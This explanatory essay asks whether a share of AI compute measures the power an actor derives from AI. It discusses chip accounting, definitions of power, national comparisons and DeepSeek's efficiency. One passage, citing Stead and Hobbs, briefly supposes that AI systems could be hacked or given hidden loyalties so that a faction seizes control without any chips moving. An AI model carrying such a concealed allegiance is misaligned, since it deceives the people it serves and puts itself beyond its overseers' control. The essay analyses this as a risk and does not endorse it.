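# Whether share of compute is a valid proxy for power derived from AI

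## What a share of compute measures, and what power it is meant to stand for

Compute share is the fraction of a stated total of AI computing capacity that one actor holds, whether that actor is a company, a government, or a faction inside either. Analysts who watch for dangerous concentrations of power use this share as a proxy for the power an actor derives from AI, which they cannot measure. Compute is practical to measure because a handful of firms design most of the world's AI chips, and their sales leave traces in company accounts and customs records. Unpublished research methods and influence over a ministry leave far fewer traces.

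Some arguments about the power of countries already rely on compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. If share of compute is a poor proxy for power, such arguments could rank countries wrongly, and a watchdog could miss a firm or faction that gains control with few chips of its own.

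### Compute and how analysts count it

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, together with rules for calculating with them. In training, the developer runs data through the model and adjusts the numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone uses it. Developers also use a good deal of computing for experiments that never become products. "Compute" is the capacity to do all these calculations, and it consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference.

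Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the computation used in a piece of work, such as a training run, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip can run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists a rated peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024. That figure is for 8-bit numbers, a compact format that gives up precision for speed.

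Chips differ widely in speed, so a plain count of them misleads. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, the research organisation converts every fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed:

$$\text{H100e} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ and $r_i$ is the rated peak of that type in 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion can change a country's standing substantially. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) cites an October 2026 estimate that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on slower chips.

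H100-equivalents are based on chips' published specifications, which Epoch AI acknowledges is a weakness. A chip's speed in practice also depends on its memory and on how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, especially when it runs AI agents, which work through long tasks and must keep a lot of text in memory. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation accounts for most of the gap. It made up about 73% of the agent-running capacity and 50% of the peak speed by mid-2026, according to a Russian news report on the same data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The share of an actor that owned only Blackwell chips would therefore rise by almost half if the analyst switched from peak speed to agent-running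 capacity. Agent-running capacity, the newer index, does not measure performance directly either. In a test with one model, a Blackwell chip delivered about half the throughput that the index predicts.

### Choosing the total

A lab's share of compute depends as much on the estimate of total compute as on the estimate of the lab's own. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the figure for the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100e. By then, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, but some of those chips were still in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, and nobody knows exactly how many. About 16 million H100e were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two.

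| Total | Size (H100e) | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20 million | 8.5% |
| Chips running, one-quarter delay | 16 million | 10.6% |
| Chips running, two-quarter delay | 12 million | 14% |
| Chips in use at five leading US developers | 6.1 million | 28% |

OpenAI has the same chips in every row. The last row adds up the median estimates in the AI Chip Users explorer for OpenAI and its four best-equipped American rivals. It shows how OpenAI compares with its direct competitors and leaves out the rest of the world's chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, repeats a warning from competition economics that applies here. Defining a market too narrowly exaggerates how concentrated it is, and defining it too broadly hides the concentration.

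None of these inputs is exact. The estimate for OpenAI has a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e, and that uncertainty alone means its share of all chips sold could be anywhere from 6% to 11%. The world total is also subject to revision. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed a double count that had inflated its total by about 5% (*Changelog*, 2026). Shares also become outdated quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an actor with 10% of the total that bought nothing for a year would end it with about 3%.

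The analyst must also decide whether to assign compute to the actor that owns it or the one that uses it. OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips, so its share by ownership is close to zero. Published figures can conflict when this choice is left unclear. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that those three, Meta and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, and that Meta alone had about a tenth of the world total. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would then have owned at most about 61%. The two claims must be based on different totals for global compute, different dates or different definitions of control.

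### Power as a relation between actors

Chips sit in a building and have an owner whether or not anyone else exists. Power does not work like that. The German sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, and Stead and Hobbs build their account of AI-driven power on his definition. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, offered a version in 1957 that is easier to apply: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He also proposed a way to measure it, as a difference between two probabilities:

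$$M = P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ acts}) - P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ does not act})$$

Suppose a cloud company rents chips to an AI developer and wants the developer to drop a product. The developer has a 10% chance of dropping it if left alone, and a 70% chance if the cloud company threatens to end the lease. On Dahl's measure, the cloud company's power over this developer in this matter is 0.6. A developer with a second supplier might ignore the same threat, and then the same chips would give the cloud company hardly any power over it. Political scientists call things like these chips power resources, meaning things an actor owns or controls that may help it to exercise power.

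A share of compute may be used to indicate more than one kind of advantage. One is having a better model than rivals, which depends chiefly on compute for research and training. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. Another is getting more AI work done than rivals, which depends on compute for inference. An actor could lead here without the best model, by running more copies of a decent one that anybody can download. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* explains why the volume of work might matter politically. Large undertakings have always needed people whom the leaders must persuade, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. A group with enough AI workers could carry out such a project without having to persuade a human workforce.

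The remaining advantage, control over people or institutions, is the only one that is power in Weber's or Dahl's sense. A superior model and a large AI workforce are power resources. Hadshar, who thinks extreme concentration is a serious danger, draws the same distinction when she writes that very good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions".

### From chips to control

Anyone who infers control from an actor's share of compute assumes that compute yields capability, that the actor uses that capability, and that this use yields power over others.

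Each link can fail independently. Meta owns more compute than OpenAI rents, but it uses a large part of that compute to select posts and advertisements for its social networks, which does not improve its most advanced models. A developer may build a very capable model and keep it off the market. A firm may also sell AI to half an industry and gain little power over its customers because they can quickly switch to a competitor.

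Compute can be only moderately correlated with power even when every link in the chain between them is strong. If each quantity depends only on the one before it, all the relations are linear, and the correlation at each of the three links is 0.8, which is high for social science, then the correlation between compute and power is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Differences in compute would then account for roughly a quarter of the variation in power. The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, but the calculation is a reason to ask for evidence on every link.

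Power can also lead to compute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a commercial loop in which access to compute enables better models, better models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. Where this loop operates, actors that are already rich and influential will tend to have the most chips. Compute and power could then be strongly correlated even if compute contributed little to that power. The correlation would still help identify who is powerful today, but it would be a poor guide to what would happen if a government took some of the chips away.

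### What makes a proxy valid

If share of compute is a valid proxy for power, actors with more compute have more power, roughly in line with the difference in their shares. Economists know that market share can fail a similar test as a measure of market power. *Artificial Intelligence* points out that a firm with a high share of production may be unable to raise its prices if new competitors can enter easily or the buyer is powerful.

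A valid proxy also tracks its target over time. The five American companies with the largest data-centre fleets raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so if share of compute is a valid proxy, their power should have grown too. The relation between share and power may also change while shares stay the same. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that this relation depends on the task. Where further gains in performance remain valuable, an actor that can sustain exponential spending on compute can keep capabilities that smaller rivals cannot reach. Where performance has a ceiling in the terms people care about, smaller rivals eventually reach it, and controls on their compute only delay them. The same share of compute would therefore give a lasting advantage on the first kind of task and a temporary lead on the second.

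The hardest requirement is that the proxy keeps working when somebody has a reason to defeat it. Goodhart's law holds that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. Export controls on chips have already given buyers such a reason. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put the Chinese share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI judged this far too few to close the gap with the largest American companies, so evasion on that scale makes the comparison less precise but doesn't reverse it. A domestic conspirator could evade detection more easily, by renting through several companies and keeping each below the size that attracts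 attention.

### Comparing countries, and watching for control within one

The older use of compute share is to compare countries. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) builds a proxy for national computing capacity from the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and finds that four countries had 74% of the listed capacity in 2023. For AI chips, Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 70% of the world's compute is in the United States. Such comparisons treat each country as a single actor. Rough data can be enough for them, since the United States would still rank ahead of China if China's 10% share were off by a factor of two.

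Share of compute is harder to use as a warning that one company or faction is gaining control inside a country. This use requires each one's share of the national total, because a country's overall share doesn't show who directs its compute. An American share of 70%, for example, could belong mostly to one dominant firm or be spread across fifty middling ones. The measure must also pick up small changes early, and the data are weak for that purpose. OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably used the most compute of any developers at the end of 2025, but the 90% intervals for their compute overlap so much that nobody can say with confidence which of them had more.

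Control of AI systems can also change hands without any chips moving. Stead and Hobbs describe how this could happen suddenly if someone hacked the systems, gave them hidden loyalties, or seized control of them by policy or force. A faction that captured a government's AI systems in this way would own no more hardware than before. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, two American AI firms propose a merger that would give them 60% of the compute used to train and run the country's AI systems, and the president tries to block it but fails. A regulator tracking compute would have noticed the merger, but by then one of the firms already held three of the nine seats on the council that directed national AI development, and it supplied the council's security systems and AI advisers. The scenario isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it describes a case in which a warning based on compute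 share would come years too late.

Some analysts think compute share, despite its faults, is the best single measure of power derived from AI. Others think efficiency and know-how matter more than the quantity of chips, and prefer to measure effective compute, which adjusts raw capacity for how well an actor uses it. Still others argue that chips, models and talent are only resources, and that an actor has power when it changes what other people do.

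## The case that compute share is the best single measure

People who rely on compute share rarely claim that only chips matter. Many start from what the security scholar Ben Buchanan called the "AI triad": the data, algorithms and compute from which developers build AI systems. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critical account of the idea's influence, Buchanan argued that compute offered the United States an unusually durable advantage, because few firms make advanced chips and governments can control their export. This reasoning led to the claim that, if an analyst can follow only one quantity, compute is the best guide to who will have capable AI and how much they can do with it.

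### A resource that governments can count and withhold

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute practical for governments to track and restrict. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users can't have the same computing time at once. Algorithms are much harder to withhold, and the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since chips have published speeds, whereas citation counts measure research talent poorly and favour older scientists. Its supply chain is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making most of the world's advanced AI chips on machines that only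 the Dutch company ASML builds.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs to AI on the same properties:

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements of how easily a government can get hold of each input, so compute could score highly on all four and still be a poor measure of power. Sastry and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that governments use public information about compute to estimate which companies and states could build the most capable general-purpose systems, but they call training compute only a "high-level proxy" for what a model can do. *The LLM Mirage* criticises policymakers for assuming that because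 compute is a bottleneck in frontier research, it also indicates how dangerous an actor's AI could be as a weapon.

### An input at every stage

The better reason to trust the measure is that developers need compute for everything they do. Researchers have found that each doubling of training compute lowers a model's error by roughly the same proportion, a pattern known as a scaling law. Developers have invested heavily based on these laws. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chips' performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from higher spending.

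Experiments need compute too, and proponents of the measure use this point to answer people who think know-how matters more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models, says that compute helps produce better algorithms, which then make compute more productive. A lab with more chips can test more ideas, so it finds more improvements. If that is right, a count of chips already captures part of a developer's advantage in methods. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, since it competes with Chinese developers and supports export controls against them.

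After training, compute limits how many people can use a model and how much work it can do for them. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its AI workload. Share of compute therefore measures research, training and use in one number, while a benchmark score measures only a finished model's quality. Gaps in compute between companies can be as wide as those between countries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

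### Heim's argument from AI workers

Lennart Heim, one of the lead authors of the 2024 paper, extended the case from single models to whole economies in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He begins with an awkward fact for anyone who thinks compute is decisive: Chinese developers had far less of it, yet he expected them to match American models within the year. (In May 2026 Anthropic still put the best American systems at least several months ahead.)

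Heim explains that training one leading model takes only a fraction of a country's compute, even in the United States. A country with few chips can still train one by reserving them for a few priority projects. He compares such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product but makes fewer units, pays more for each one, and has little capacity left to try new designs. A competitor with ten factories can spread its fixed costs over a much larger output.

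Heim focuses on the cognitive work that AI systems do, and asks readers to think of these systems as "virtual employees". Each needs compute to run, so a country with ten times the compute of another can employ about ten times as many, even if both countries have equally good models. These employees can work in fields from drug discovery to AI research. Their work raises productivity, which strengthens the economy and, over time, the country's power.

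A simple formula shows what this argument assumes. The number of AI workers a country can run is

$$N = \frac{C \times s}{k}$$

where $C$ is the country's compute, $s$ is the fraction it uses to run AI workers, and $k$ is the compute that each worker needs. The ratio of workers equals the ratio of compute only if $s$ and $k$ are the same in both countries. Suppose the United States has 6.4 times China's compute but uses 40% of it for AI workers, while China uses 80%. The American workforce would then be 3.2 times as large. If Chinese models also needed half as much compute for the same work, the lead would shrink to 1.6.

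The 6.4 in that example is the ratio of the shares in Heim's chart, which gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%. In his text, however, he writes that America has "roughly 10 times" as much. Using 10 instead of 6.4 would raise the predicted size of the American AI workforce by more than half. The October 2026 shares, over 70% and about 10%, imply a ratio of around seven.

### Compute in the contest between countries

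The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* states the position most bluntly, answering the question in its title "in a word: compute". The group, which publishes forecasts of AI development, expects China to lag the United States by three to six months through 2028. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the chips suitable for AI development and China had 15%.

The forecast gap is small because AI Futures Project thinks progress depends on the compute in a single project. It estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China combines 10% of the world's compute in one national project, while the leading American company reaches 15–20% on its own. America's fivefold lead over China in total compute therefore shrinks to a lead of 1.5 to 2 times between their top projects.

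Critics reply that China might make up the difference with talent, since it graduates twice as many science and engineering PhDs. AI Futures Project answers that algorithmic secrets leak quickly between companies and countries, and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, multiplying the research workforce by 1,000 while compute stays fixed speeds up progress only 25-fold. It concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would barely matter.

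That conclusion is premature. If progress scales as a constant power of workforce size, the model's figures imply an exponent of about 0.47, because $1000^{0.47} \approx 25$. Four times the talent would then speed up research by about 1.9 times, which could offset much or all of a 1.5- to 2-fold lead in compute. AI Futures Project has a stronger argument when it doubts that China has such an advantage at all, since American companies recruit worldwide.

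*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to oil. Both are scarce and have economic and military value, and a few actors control much of the supply. Limited access to oil seriously handicapped Germany and Japan in the Second World War, especially after the American embargo on Japan in 1941. Compute has stayed scarce even as algorithms have become more efficient, because developers use the savings to train larger models and serve more customers. IAPS notes that a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much as one did five years earlier, adjusted for inflation.

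IAPS also responds to John Villasenor's argument, made for the Brookings Institution, that a chip shortage pushes Chinese companies to become more efficient. It replies that if a shortage were an advantage overall, companies would be selling their chips and compute-poor universities would be producing more and more of the new algorithms. This is good evidence that developers benefit from more compute. The oil comparison, though, shows only that falling below some minimum is disastrous, and a proxy for power has to work above that minimum too. An army can't fight without fuel, but having twice its rival's fuel doesn't necessarily make it twice as strong.

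In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy link the balance of power to which countries host compute. Their financial model estimates the value of a 100-megawatt data centre over twelve years in each of ten countries, given assumptions about construction, equipment, electricity, taxes, revenue and time to completion. Delay is the costliest problem. Opening a year late costs an American data centre about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion value, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The United Arab Emirates ranks first and the United States second, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth.

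The model explains where companies will want to build, but it doesn't estimate how much power a country gains from hosting data centres, and China isn't among its ten countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue separately that a host government can tax and inspect data centres, impose conditions on their operators, and run military AI without depending on foreign suppliers who might cut it off in a crisis. They also suggest that a country or bloc could gain leverage like that of the OPEC oil producers. Even a single-digit share of the world's compute might be enough, if the holder could credibly threaten to take it offline. Compute would then be a source of power, but an actor's power could be far out of proportion to its share.

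### When the share would mislead

Most of these authors name conditions under which they would stop trusting the measure. Their arguments all depend on more compute continuing to produce better AI, and IAPS concedes that nobody knows for sure whether it will. Sastry and colleagues add that the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls every year. Compute share is therefore most informative when the advantage comes from being ahead of everyone else, and least informative when a fixed level of capability is enough to do harm. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system, reached superhuman performance at predicting protein shapes with about a hundredth of the training compute of models like GPT-4. Models that anyone can download also weaken the measure, because many people can run them on their own machines and no central owner's share reflects that use.

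Chip counts can also be incomplete. According to RAND, TSMC made around three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for the Chinese company Huawei, which had ordered them through a proxy in breach of export controls. The dies gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s, none of which would appear in a count of lawful sales.

A country's share of existing chips may also be a poor guide to its share in the near future. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it allowed large exports of advanced chips. Over a longer period, China's own chip industry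 could also change the two countries' shares. AI Futures Project expects compute to favour America if the decisive advances come in 2027 or 2028, but thinks China would be in a strong position if they came in the 2030s.

Accurate national totals can still mislead because they don't show who directs the compute. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy acknowledge that a country hosting foreign-owned data centres doesn't automatically control the models trained there.

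The most damaging concession to this position is that a country with less compute could still gain an advantage by putting AI to use faster. Astral Codex Ten expects America's lead in compute to carry over to its models, but thinks China could still win on applications by putting slightly weaker AI into factories, drones and public services sooner. Anthropic agrees that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in the models themselves. Heim considers deployment at scale America's real advantage because America has the chips for it. If China puts its smaller stock of compute to work faster, compute share would show how many AI workers each country could employ but wrongly suggest that America employs more.

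## The case that efficiency and know-how count for more than quantity

A developer can get more out of fewer chips by putting AI to use faster or by building better models. Two labs with identical clusters can produce very different models, because one has cleaner data, a better design, or software that wastes less chip time. If such differences are large, ranking developers by compute share gives the wrong order, and outsiders may not find out until a model appears. Some people add that developers who are short of chips learn to use them well.

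Differences in efficiency would have to be very large to offset the differences in compute. Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-model companies as having about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Such a company would need methods ten times as efficient to match the leaders, and it would have to keep those methods to itself, because the tenfold gap would remain if the leaders adopted them too. DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that seemed to do this.

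### The training run behind DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek (2024) reported that the final training of its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which are from the same generation as the H100 and could legally be sold to China until October 2023. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, accounted for nearly all of that cost and took just under two months on 2,048 chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

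Much of the saving came from how DeepSeek designed and trained V3, which a count of chips would not capture. The model has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word, because a router sends each token to just a few of the model's many small "experts". If some experts receive most of the tokens, others sit idle and the chips do less useful work. Earlier developers discouraged this with a penalty during training, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router after every training step to send slightly fewer tokens to overloaded experts and slightly more to underused ones. The company also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and had the chips exchange data while they were calculating.

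The $5.6 million covers one successful run. DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and trial experiments. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, and the cost table doesn't include that model's training. The figure is also based on the price of renting chips, not buying them. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, put the cost of 50,000 chips of this generation at about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips would cost about $40 million, seven times the reported figure.

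Amodei, who runs Anthropic, chose 50,000 chips because DeepSeek reportedly had that many, though he could not confirm it. The world had about 6 million H100e at the end of 2024, if we work back from the chips sold by the end of 2025 at a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. The cluster that trained V3 was about 0.03% of that total, while DeepSeek's reported fleet was up to 0.8%, close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of barely 1%. People who compared V3's cluster with an American company's whole fleet made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

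### How markets and governments read it

The wider public noticed DeepSeek in January 2025, when it released R1. R1 added a second stage of training to V3, in which the model practised reasoning through problems and was rewarded for correct answers. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, apparently because investors concluded that developers would need fewer chips. Amodei found the drop baffling, and IAPS later pointed out that Nvidia had since become the most valuable company in history. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, caused less alarm in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it mostly moved Chinese shares, with two rival AI developers losing more than 9% and the chipmaker SMIC gaining 10%.

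Commentators drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's success. Villasenor, who credited American export controls with making Chinese companies efficient, expected China to have both efficiency and capacity once it made its own advanced chips. Amodei thought the success made the controls more important, because better methods would let China do more with every chip it obtained. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have concluded that chips matter less. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), Beijing still favours hardware, and even V3 did not change that.

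Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government anticipated DeepSeek. This supports the claim that analysts who count chips can miss important advances, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's methods were secret. Two of V3's main techniques had already appeared in its predecessor, V2, and DeepSeek published the V3 report a month before the markets reacted, so anyone tracking research as closely as chip sales could have read it by then.

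### A point on an existing trend

Amodei's main reply was that V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of any given quality was falling about fourfold a year across the industry. V3 appeared about a year after American developers had built the models it rivalled, and he judged it somewhat worse than them, a difference equivalent to halving the training budget. Together, these imply that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, Sonnet cost only about 5.4 times as much as V3, so V3 was slightly behind the trend.

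The result depends on the fourfold rate, which Amodei called a guess, and he had a commercial and political interest in making DeepSeek look ordinary. His team's 2020 estimate, which covered only algorithms, was 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, the expected saving would be about 3.4-fold. V3 would then beat the trend by a factor of 1.6, which would be impressive engineering but much less than tenfold.

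Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, against a speculative $4 \times 10^{25}$ for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Amodei argues that training by trial and error was new, so raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million still produced huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected this to stop once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on that stage. If he is right, compute share is least reliable as a proxy just after a new method arrives, before the richest developers have had time to scale it up.

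### Hooker's critique of training compute

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticizes the use of training compute to decide which models are risky. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a 2023 American executive order set one at $10^{26}$. Hooker argues that the relation between compute and performance changes too quickly for any such threshold to keep its meaning.

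Hooker's best-known examples are small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes such gains to cleaner training data, new model designs, and further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. She also points to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one.

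These examples count parameters, however, and parameters are not compute. A common approximation for training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training. Falcon 180B trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. Falcon therefore had 22 times the parameters but only about 5 times the compute. A model that wins with a fifth of the compute is still good evidence for Hooker, but much weaker evidence than the parameter counts suggest. Size had become a poor guide even for the best models, which by December 2024 were about a tenth as large as GPT-4, as Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, found.

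The winning models in her pairs are also newer than the losers, by seven months for Llama and nearly two years for Aya, so their wins partly reflect progress across the whole field. That progress is a serious problem for a fixed legal threshold. It is less of a problem for compute share, which compares actors at the same moment, when they can draw on much the same published research.

V3 supports Hooker's argument better than her own example does. By the formula above, it took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, a third of the EU threshold, yet it performed about as well as leading models of its day. Epoch AI notes that, among models of similar age, the best American and Chinese ones are not always those with the most training compute, and suspects that xAI used compute inefficiently in training Grok 3 and Grok 4. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that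 small models sometimes outperform larger ones, but the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Both observations can be roughly right if a developer needs a great deal of compute to join the leading group, and skill then strongly affects its rank within that group.

Predicting specific abilities is even harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on individual tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. An analyst therefore can't infer from compute alone that a developer's model will be good at a particular task, such as finding software flaws. A score averaged over many tasks could still rise steadily with compute, because irregularities in one task may offset those in another.

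Some of Hooker's objections apply to training thresholds but not to compute share. She notes that a developer can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by generating several answers and picking the best. Neither adds to training compute, but the chips that do this work count toward an actor's total compute. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to answer because the compute that produced the stronger model belongs to someone else. Even *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends thresholds, calls them one tool among many, and Hooker recommends an index that combines several measures.

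### Does scarcity make developers efficient?

A shortage of compute might plausibly push labs to become more efficient. A risky new design that fails wastes far more money in a huge training run than in a small one, so rich labs may stay with methods they trust. Epoch AI suggests that labs with little compute have more reason to gamble on designs that could save a lot of it. Graylin argues that the shortage did increase efficiency in China, and says that America's lead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while the export controls tightened. He doesn't explain how he measured the lead, and reasoning models, which appeared in the same years, helped trailing labs everywhere.

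DeepSeek may not have been very short of chips. Its reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what Amodei thought the major American companies had, and he credits its advances to talented engineers rather than export controls. Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, produced many of the field's most important ideas, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and reasoning models. Experiments use most of the leading labs' research compute, so a shortage may make a company more efficient in some ways while slowing its research overall.

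Efficiency can also make a large stock of chips more valuable. Amodei agrees with IAPS that developers use the compute they save in training to build better models. As for running models, suppose one country can run 100,000 AI workers and another 10,000, and a published method then halves the compute each worker needs. The first country gains 100,000 workers and the second gains 10,000. The ratio stays the same, but the gap doubles from 90,000 to 180,000, which is an advantage to the first country as long as it has useful work for the extra workers. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can gain in this way from its discoveries.

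Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is the most promising way for a company with few chips to gain on its rivals, because it mainly helps whoever is behind. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Epoch AI notes that only about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models, whereas pre-training DeepSeek's V3 took 14.8 trillion. Smaller models lose more of the original's ability. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 answered 71.5% of the questions correctly, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1% and 33.8%.

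Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can be worth several times more compute but probably can't close a tenfold gap. Distillation also gives a follower no direct way to overtake the leader, and the leader can withhold its best models. If so, compute share would usually identify the leading developer correctly but overstate its lead over the second.

### DeepSeek by late 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and described it as three to six months behind the best models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the lag at about eight months. V4 scored 90% on the public GPQA test, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GPT-5.5 led by 460 points on CAISI's overall scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about twelve times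 V4's. CAISI is hardly neutral, but it chose its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported results.

V4's cost advantage was also smaller than it first appeared. Graylin writes that Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as leading American ones that score only slightly higher. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of similar ability, and found that V4 cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the test. Much of what customers save comes from buying a less capable model.

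DeepSeek's V4 needed only 27% of its predecessor's compute to run, according to Data Phoenix's *DeepSeek continues to challenge closed source competitors with DeepSeek V4*, but DeepSeek still limited access to the larger version, blaming a shortage of high-end compute. ChinaTalk cites Chinese reporting that a training run failed in mid-2025 while DeepSeek was adapting to different chips, and that the company postponed work on generating images and other media because it lacked compute and cash.

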